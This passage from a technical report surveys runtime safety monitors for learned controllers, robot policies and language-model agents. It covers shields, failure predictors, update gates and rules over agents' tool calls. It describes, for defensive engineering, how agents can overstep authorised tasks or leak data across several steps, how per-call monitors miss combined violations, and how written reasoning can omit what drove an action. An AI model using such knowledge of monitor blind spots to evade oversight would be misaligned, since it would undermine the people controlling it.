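Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this with a risk budget that the monitor updates at each step. Suppose 5% remains, and an action has a 10% probability of leading to a state where the risk is at least 20%. That outcome uses 2 percentage points of the budget, which leaves 3 points for the other 90% of cases, or a budget of about 3.3% in each. The shield blocks an action if the minimum risks of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to more than the remaining budget.

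A cautious shield that is learned from experience can also hinder training. At first, it blocks unexplored actions as well as dangerous ones, so the controller can't collect the data that would show which unexplored actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine those steps would be unprotected, and developers would have to explain in the safety argument what protects people during them.

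### Predicting failure from value estimates

A shield needs a model of the environment. If nobody can write or learn one, a monitor can try to recognise from past runs how failures begin. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, do this with Q-values. For each available action, a Q-value is the controller's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now. The method works as follows:

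1. Developers run the finished controller many times and label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. They group states with similar Q-values by dividing each value by a number *d* and rounding up. With *d* = 5, a state with the values 12 and 17 becomes (3, 4), and so does a state with 14 and 19.
3. They describe each run by a list of the groups that occurred in it.
4. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, learns which combinations of groups precede a violation.
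5. During operation, the monitor updates the list at every step and calculates the probability of a violation. It raises an alarm if the upper end of a confidence interval around this probability reaches 50%.

The grouping makes the task much smaller. In a simulated drive on a three-lane highway, it reduced 115,730 different states to 136 groups. The other two tests were standard control problems. In Cart-Pole a cart balances a pole without leaving its track, and in Mountain-Car a weak car builds up momentum to climb a hill. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs:

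| Task | Unsafe runs | Predicted | False alarms | Steps left after a correct alarm: average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 105 | 67 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 | 57 |
| Highway | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor's results are excellent on the two control problems, but on the highway it missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues also report precision and recall of about 97% for the highway task, but these are averages weighted by the number of safe and unsafe runs. Since 94% of the runs were safe, the averages mostly reflect the safe runs. In the worst case, an alarm leaves only one step to react, which is too little for a fallback that needs several.

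The highway task is also the closest to a real application, because the car can observe only part of its surroundings. Counting how often each group occurred, instead of only whether it did, made predictions late in a run more accurate but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

The width of the confidence interval depends on how much the trees disagree, divided by the square root of their number, so the interval shrinks when developers add trees, even if they add no data. It is useful as an adjustable threshold, but it is not guaranteed to contain the true probability 95% of the time.

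Zolfagharian and colleagues call their monitor black-box because it does not read the network's hidden layers. But it needs the Q-values, which a supplier's controller may not provide. It also works only when the controller chooses from a limited set of separate actions, such as "brake" or "change lane". Like other monitors trained on failures, it needs new data whenever developers retrain the controller.

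More recent work applies failure prediction to agents based on language models. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from recorded runs how often one type of situation follows another and calculates the probability that the agent stays safe. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates the probability of a violation within a set number of steps and uses a separate model for each category of task.

### Learning that continues in operation

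So far, this report has assumed that the component stops learning before release. Adaptive flight control has long been an exception. In the 2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 to test neural networks that adjusted the flight controls in the air after simulated failures. Such a system has to adapt because a controller tuned for an intact aircraft may not be able to fly a damaged one.

*MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a report for NASA by Schumann and He (2020), lists seven features that make software hard to verify, such as random elements, an unpredictable running time and a dependence on everything that has happened before. Models trained before release have three of these features, while models that learn in operation have six and possibly the seventh. The dependence on history makes faults especially hard to investigate, because investigators cannot reproduce a fault unless the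 system has stored the data behind every update.

Schumann and He also state that a good update must reflect a real change in the system or its environment, such as a failure, and must not pick up artificial effects. A monitor that compares current values with a stored baseline has difficulty telling the two apart.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an aircraft's angle reading differs from a baseline by 1 degree. A faulty sensor drifts by 0.1 degrees per hour, and the learning controller gradually compensates for the false reading. With a fixed baseline, the alarm comes after 10 hours. If the baseline is the average reading over the last 10 hours, it follows the drift and stays only half a degree behind, so the monitor still hasn't raised an alarm after 100 hours, when the reading is wrong by 10 degrees.

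A fixed baseline fails in the opposite case. If the aircraft now carries a heavier load and has correctly learned to fly at a slightly different angle, the monitor raises an alarm on every flight until someone switches it off. Using both baselines helps, because the moving one detects sudden changes and the fixed one shows how much the system has changed since its last approval. If the total change is large, someone checks the sensor against an independent one.

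Safety limits taken from the hazard analysis don't depend on the controller's normal behaviour, so they still apply when that behaviour changes. For example, the tank overflows at 100 litres whatever its controller has learned. A shield built from such limits stays valid while the policy changes, as long as the model of the environment is right. This is a strong reason to prefer a shield to a monitor such as SMARLA for a controller that keeps learning.

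### Monitoring the learning process itself

A system that learns in operation also needs a property that shows whether it has learned enough. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho illustrate such a property with an invented police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts. The program receives a reward between 0 and 3 for each shift, depending on the seriousness of the crimes the patrol discovers. Six shifts and three locations give 18 states, and three possible destinations in each state give 54 combinations of state and action.

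The monitor uses the recorded shifts to estimate how the situation changes after each decision and what reward follows. It then calculates the value of the current policy in every state, and the bias and standard deviation that limited data cause in this estimate. The example property requires the bias to stay below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2%, in all 18 states. In simulation, both fell as data accumulated. When the monitor first reported "satisfied", the actual error was smaller than the estimated bias.

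The monitor must store past shifts and have access to the policy. The method also requires trying every action in every state, which is easy with 54 combinations but much harder in the highway simulation, where 115,730 states and five actions give almost 580,000. The calculation also assumes that the environment stays the same. If crime moved from the docks to the station after a year, the old records would dominate the estimates for a long time, and the monitor could keep reporting "satisfied". A well-estimated policy can still be dangerous, so this property can supplement the safety properties but cannot replace them.

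Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho propose a second property, the ratio between the value of the current policy and that of the best one. The best policy is unknown while learning continues, so the monitor has to estimate its value, and simply taking the highest estimate is too optimistic. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high on average. They therefore divide the records into two sets, using one to find the best policy and the other to calculate its value.

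### Gates, held-out checks and rollback

The same separation of data protects a system against bad updates. Instead of changing the active model directly, the system trains a copy, and the copy replaces the active version only if it passes a gate. A gate can work as follows:

1. The system freezes the copy and gives it a version number, together with the data that produced it.
2. It tests the copy on a fixed set that covers the hazards and the original operating conditions. This shows whether the model has forgotten anything.
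3. It tests the copy on recent data that it kept out of training. This shows whether the model has learned anything useful.
4. Developers rebuild or retest every monitor that depends on the model's internal values.
5. The copy runs silently beside the active version for a while, and the system records where their answers differ.

Each condition needs its own minimum result. Suppose a pedestrian detector learns from its first winter in service:

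| Share of pedestrians found | Active version | Updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Summer images | 97% | 91% |
| Winter images | 85% | 94% |
| Average | 91% | 92.5% |

The average has improved, but the copy misses three times as many people in summer. A gate that checked only the average would approve it.

Frequent updates also give a weak gate more chances to approve a harmful one. If one update in ten is harmful and the gate approves 5% of the harmful ones, a harmful update gets through about every four years with weekly updates and almost twice a year with daily updates. Reusing the same test data to check each update makes this worse, just as reusing test data causes problems when developers choose a threshold.

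Updates to the monitor should also have to pass tests before deployment. In three of the five environments that Brorholt and colleagues tested, reward fell temporarily after they updated the shield, because the controller had to learn to act under different restrictions. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the share of unsafe runs from 8.2% to 0% in the gravity task but raised it from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task. Developers should therefore test the controller and its shield together.

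To roll back to the last approved version, the system has to keep that version along with its monitor, thresholds and baseline. It should also set aside the data behind the failed update, or the next round of learning may repeat the mistake. Developers need to write down in advance what triggers a rollback. With a post-shield, a rising number of replaced actions is a good candidate if training punished such actions. If training credited them with the replacement's reward, a high number is normal and is little evidence of a problem.

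When an aircraft loses part of a wing, its controller has to adapt within seconds. A gate or rollback is too slow, and the last approved version may no longer be able to fly the aircraft. Engineers can instead limit how large the learned correction may become and how fast it may change, and have a monitor check the aircraft's actual response. The limits have to be wide enough for the worst damage the aircraft should survive, so they also allow a wrong correction of the same size.

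## Monitoring generative robot policies and language-model agents

When a model generates actions, text or plans, an unusual output may be just as good as the usual one. A robot told to clear a table can start with the cup or the plate, grip the cup by its handle or its rim, and pass a vase on either side. For a pedestrian detector, by contrast, each image has one right answer, even if nobody knows it while the car is driving.

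The task also changes during operation, because a user sets it in a sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate". Sensors can measure a robot's joint angles but not some of the most important properties, such as whether the robot is staying within the task it was authorised to do.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes two practical obstacles to monitoring. Ensembles need too much computation for models of this size, and developers rarely have access to the data used to train the pretrained parts. If those data come from the whole internet, it is also unclear what would count as an out-of-distribution input.

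### Plans that contradict each other

Many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. A common type samples a short sequence of future actions, carries out the first few and then samples a new sequence. Because consecutive sequences overlap, the policy predicts some of its movements more than once. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in a monitor called Sentinel. Its first part, STAC, works as follows:

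1. At each planning step, the monitor has the policy sample many action sequences instead of one.
2. It takes the part that overlaps with the previous step's samples and calculates a statistical distance between the two sets.
3. It adds up these distances from the start of the run.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

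Comparing sets of plans rather than single plans matters because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample "left" at one step and "right" at the next. Those two plans differ greatly, but the sets at both steps contain both options, so the distance between the sets remains small.

STAC cannot detect a policy that does the wrong thing without acting erratically, such as placing an object in the wrong location. Sentinel's second part covers this case with a vision-language model. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to respond. They accept this delay because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one.

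In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and in 41% after the researchers changed the box's size and proportions. For both conditions together, the monitors performed as follows:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to successful runs, from a pretrained image model | 100% | 68% |
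| STAC | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o with a single image | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with video | 77% | 91% |
| STAC and GPT-4o with video | 100% | 87% |

With the changed boxes, the similarity monitor rejected every successful run because it treated an unfamiliar box as a failure. Adding GPT-4o to STAC caught the last 1% of failures but raised the share of false alarms from 6% to 13%. The combination was more useful under changes that mainly made the policy fail without acting erratically, where STAC alone caught 44% of the failures and the two together caught 93%.

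Sentinel also monitored a real robot that had to push a chair. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The threshold is also uncertain because it came from only ten successful runs. Even setting it at the highest total from ten runs would guarantee only a false alarm rate below about 9%.

### Signs of failure in a robot model's features

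A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and produces actions. One model can perform many tasks, so training a separate monitor for each task would be impractical. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of failure that different tasks share. It found that when a VLA was failing, the values in its last hidden layer moved into the same region, called the "failure zone", for different tasks.

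Their monitor is a small neural network that reads these values and computes a failure score. To train it, developers label each whole run as a success or failure, without marking when the failure began. In one version, the network gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up. The researchers use conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies over time, which allows for normal changes in the score.

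In simulation, Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of training and measured how well each monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones. A score of 50 is no better than guessing:

| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up the values | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
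| STAC with ten samples | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| STAC with one sample | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 |

OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are VLAs, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are collections of simulated tasks. STAC does not work with OpenVLA, which predicts only one action at a time. SAFE never did badly, though it was not the best in every column, whereas the Mahalanobis distance and STAC each performed close to chance in one test. STAC used ten samples here but 256 in its original experiments, and the smaller number may have put it at a disadvantage. Sampling even ten action sequences instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

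These scores use the highest value each run reached. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, as in the earlier LIBERO-Spatial example, this measure can make a monitor look better than it is. The threshold's guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, but Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on known tasks and then applied it to new ones. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures.

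Tests of SAFE on a real robot arm covered 13 tasks with 60 runs each, half of them failures. The version that adds up scores over time was best at ranking failed runs above successful ones. In the examples shown, the alarm came after the robot froze or an object slipped from its gripper.

An alarm from such a monitor does not show what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a way to make the activations readable by breaking a layer's values down into a larger set of basis features and naming these after concepts. On a real robot, the concept labels come from the arm's movement, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in the camera image. The experiments test whether the names still fit in new runs and whether the policy's actions depend on the named features. Both must hold before an engineer can trust an explanation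 such as "the hand has closed but holds nothing".

### New scenes, new wording and other models

SAFE's calibration runs may not resemble the robot's actual work. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with extra objects on the table, cluttered backgrounds, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their version of SAFE adds runs under altered conditions to the training and calibration data. They had the robot repeat the task under each altered condition, because its actions and internal values may change too.

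The table gives F1 scores, averaged over nine threshold settings:

| Policy | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases. But on the real robot with π0, both scored lower than a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor gets a high F1 score when failures are common, as the earlier threshold tests showed. The average also includes threshold settings that a team might never choose, so SAFE may still be useful on this robot. Still, the low scores show that good results in simulation are not enough to justify using the monitor on a real robot in changed conditions.

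Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained and calibrated only on their smaller set of real runs. This is useful because real failures are hard to collect. They acknowledge that the altered runs do not restore the statistical guarantee, and that the monitor may still fail under changes those runs did not include.

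*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no recorded failures. It raises an alarm if either of two signals exceeds its threshold. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features from those in the training data, calculated separately for each position in the action sequence. The second is a consistency check that takes less computation and compares only the sequences the policy has already produced.

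The consistency check accounts for speed by dividing the average difference between the previous plan and the new one by the distance the new plan covers. Suppose the previous plan put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm at three successive moments, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and the new plan covers 2 cm, so the score is 0.5. The same average difference in a movement of 20 cm would score 0.05. The monitor then smooths the scores by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one, so that a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm. However, this also delays the response to a lasting change. If the score jumps to a higher level and stays there, the smoothed value takes about seven planning steps to rise halfway to that level.

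The researchers tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for the simulated tasks and one of the real ones:

| Test | STAC, 32 samples | Cheap consistency check | Feature distance | Both new signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
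| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, real kitchen task | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| π0.5, real kitchen task | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

STAC was nearly perfect for X-VLA in simulation but poor for the same model in a real kitchen, so changing the model or the task can matter as much as changing the monitor. Combining the two new signals made the results more even across tasks, but the combination did much worse than the consistency check alone in the last row. The method increased computing time by only 1.3% to 2.2%.

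Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a failure in which both the features and the actions look normal, for example when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does. They also say nobody should rely on their monitor alone for safety, especially around people.

Other faults are easier to detect because they contradict a physical measurement. *ActFovea* (2026) compares movement in the camera image with the robot's movement, a check that does not depend on what the user asked for. If the arm has moved but the view has not changed as expected, the image may be out of date. In trials that replayed frozen images to the robot, the monitor triggered a safe stop every time.

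### A completed task can still cause harm

Sentinel, SAFE and the later monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task. If the robot struck someone's hand while putting a bowl on a plate, the run would still count as a success. Task failure is therefore only a proxy for danger, and either can occur without the other.

Engineers still need fixed rules that apply to every instruction, such as the limit described earlier on a box's speed near a human inspector. A monitor for task failure can run alongside these rules. Engineers also need to choose the monitor's fallback carefully, because stopping can create a new hazard, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

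### Writing a rule over an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent pursues a goal by calling tools, such as programs that read files, run code or send messages. Each call has a name and explicit arguments, and a monitor can check both before the call takes effect. This makes some properties of an agent much easier to check than those of a camera-based detector.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent may read customer records and may also email people outside the company, because some of its tasks require one or the other. The hazard is that confidential data leaves the company. Engineers could write this rule:

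After the agent has read a confidential record, it sends no message outside the company unless a person has approved that message.

In temporal logic, with O for "at some earlier point in this task", the rule becomes:

G ((external message and O confidential read) ⇒ approved)

To enforce it, engineers place the monitor between the agent and its tools. A request to send an email triggers the check. If the condition fails, the monitor holds the message and asks a person. One task might produce this trace:

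| Step | Request | Monitor's record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a complaint marked confidential | Confidential read: yes | Allow |
| 2 | Send a summary to the head of service | Recipient inside the company | Allow |
| 3 | Send the summary to an outside consultant | Recipient outside, no approval | Hold and ask |
| 4 | Send the same message after approval | Approval matches message and recipient | Allow |

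The log has to contain everything the rule refers to, and enough to investigate the verdict afterwards:

| Log field | Why the monitor or investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Task and agent identifiers | To connect the steps that belong together |
| Time and sequence number | To establish that the read came before the message |
| Tool name and full arguments | To identify the recipient and the content |
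| Confidentiality label of each record | To decide whether the restriction applies |
| Approval, with approver and exact message | To prevent an approval from covering a different message |
| Verdict, response and result of the call | To confirm that the monitor actually stopped the message |

The rule is stricter than the hazard requires. It holds even a harmless message about office hours if the agent has read a confidential record earlier, because the monitor does not check whether the message contains anything from that record. Engineers could have another model compare the message with the record, which would reduce needless interruptions but put a learned component inside the monitor. The rule also works only if the labels are correct and it covers every tool that can send data out.

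The requirement that "the agent stays within its authorised task" is harder to turn into a rule. One solution is to write down the permitted tools, records and recipients, and a spending limit, at the start of each task. But a user who asks an agent to "sort out my trip to Lyon" has not said whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, and someone has to decide this before a monitor can enforce it. If a language model derives the permissions from the request, it may get them wrong, and the monitor will then enforce the wrong limits.

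### Violations spread over many steps

In the example above, the company permits reading a confidential record and permits writing to an outside consultant. Only the combination breaks the rule, so a monitor that checks each call separately would miss the violation.

Amounts can add up in the same way. Suppose an agent may grant refunds of up to €100 each and €500 per task. Six refunds of €90 all satisfy the first limit but total €540. The monitor has to keep a running total and refuse the sixth refund before the money leaves the account. It must also continue the same total if one agent passes part of the task to another.

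A simple rule can't detect every unwanted sequence of actions. An agent asked to repair one program may gradually change others, each time for a plausible reason. A monitor could compare every changed file with the written permissions, or give the full record of the agent's actions to another language model and ask whether the work still matches the request. It could also predict failures, as ProbGuard and SafetyDrift do.

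Even rare false alarms add up over a long task, and a person who has to approve something in almost every task may soon stop reading the requests. It may be better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo and to record weaker warning signs for later review.

### Tool calls, text, activations and written reasoning

Engineers can monitor an agent through its tool calls, its final text, its internal activations or the reasoning that some models write before they answer or act. An activation probe, such as SAFE's detector, is a small classifier that reads a hidden layer. Gu and colleagues report that similar classifiers have worked well for distinguishing truthful answers from invented ones in language models.

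| Data | What it can represent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which action the agent requested, with which arguments, in what order | Why it did so, and whether the user would have agreed |
| Final text | Whether the answer is relevant, correct or harmful | What the agent did before answering |
| Activations, read by a probe | An internal pattern that accompanied failures or false answers in labelled examples | Whether the pattern has the same meaning in a new task or a retrained model |
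| Written reasoning | A stated plan, assumption or intention, possibly before the agent acts | Whether the text is a complete account of what determined the action |

Tool calls are the best choice for monitoring a limit on payments or recipients, because the limit applies to the action itself and the monitor does not have to infer the agent's intention. The final text is the natural choice for checking the quality of an answer, but it can hide much of what the agent did to produce it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) mentions endless loops, invalid arguments, partly completed tasks and correct answers reached through unsafe actions.

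A probe cannot easily detect whether an action is authorised. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user requested in one task and a serious violation in another. This depends on the permissions, which a probe can use only if the model's activations represent them reliably. Probes are better suited to conditions that recur across tasks, such as a robot losing its grip. Like other activation monitors, they need access to the model's internals.

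An agent's written reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. If an agent writes that it will email "all customers" when the user meant one, a monitor can require confirmation. But reasoning without warning signs is only weak evidence that the action is safe, because it may omit some of what influenced the model. A safety argument should therefore not rely on this text alone, and rules over tool calls should apply regardless of what the agent has written.

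### What monitoring in production looks like

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed systems, including 37 academic publications and 39 websites for monitoring tools. Traditional models, such as regression and decision trees, appeared in 51 sources, generative models in 50 and other deep networks in 28. Many sources covered more than one kind.

| | Traditional models | Deep networks | Generative models |
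|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input signals | Input values, predictions, reference data | Largely the same | Prompts and responses, records of agents' steps, written reasoning |
| Typical detection techniques | Statistical tests, comparison of distributions, fixed rules | Largely the same | Assessment by another language model |
| Frequency | Scheduled or real-time | Scheduled, real-time and mixed in similar proportions | Mostly real-time |
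| Typical automatic response | Retraining | Retraining | Blocking or changing an output |

Simple thresholds were common for all three kinds, and generative systems also need them for response times, costs and error rates. The reviewed sources used only language models to assess written reasoning, so these monitors need their own evidence of reliability, as SMIRK's autoencoder does.

How often a monitor runs depends partly on the response it triggers. A monitor that blocks harmful messages must check each one before it is sent, whereas a comparison of this month's input data with last month's can run overnight. An agent may need both rules that check each call immediately and a scheduled review that looks for patterns across many tasks.

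Detection and alerts were mostly automatic, but people still did much of the work of choosing what to measure and finding the cause of an alarm. No source covered monitoring of the whole system, from data preparation and the model to agents' actions, computing equipment and effects on the business. Only one source covered models that run on local devices, the setting closest to a robot or a car.

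These counts show what researchers and vendors describe, not which methods work best. They also depend on which sources each review selected. An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), was not limited to production and drew on 136 works, 100 of them academic. The 2026 review excluded methods with only benchmark or simulation results and no link to practical use, so it offers little information about experimental robot monitors.

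The evidence for the tools is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine tested the monitor in live production. Evidence was especially limited for generative AI, where most of it consisted of vendors' claims.
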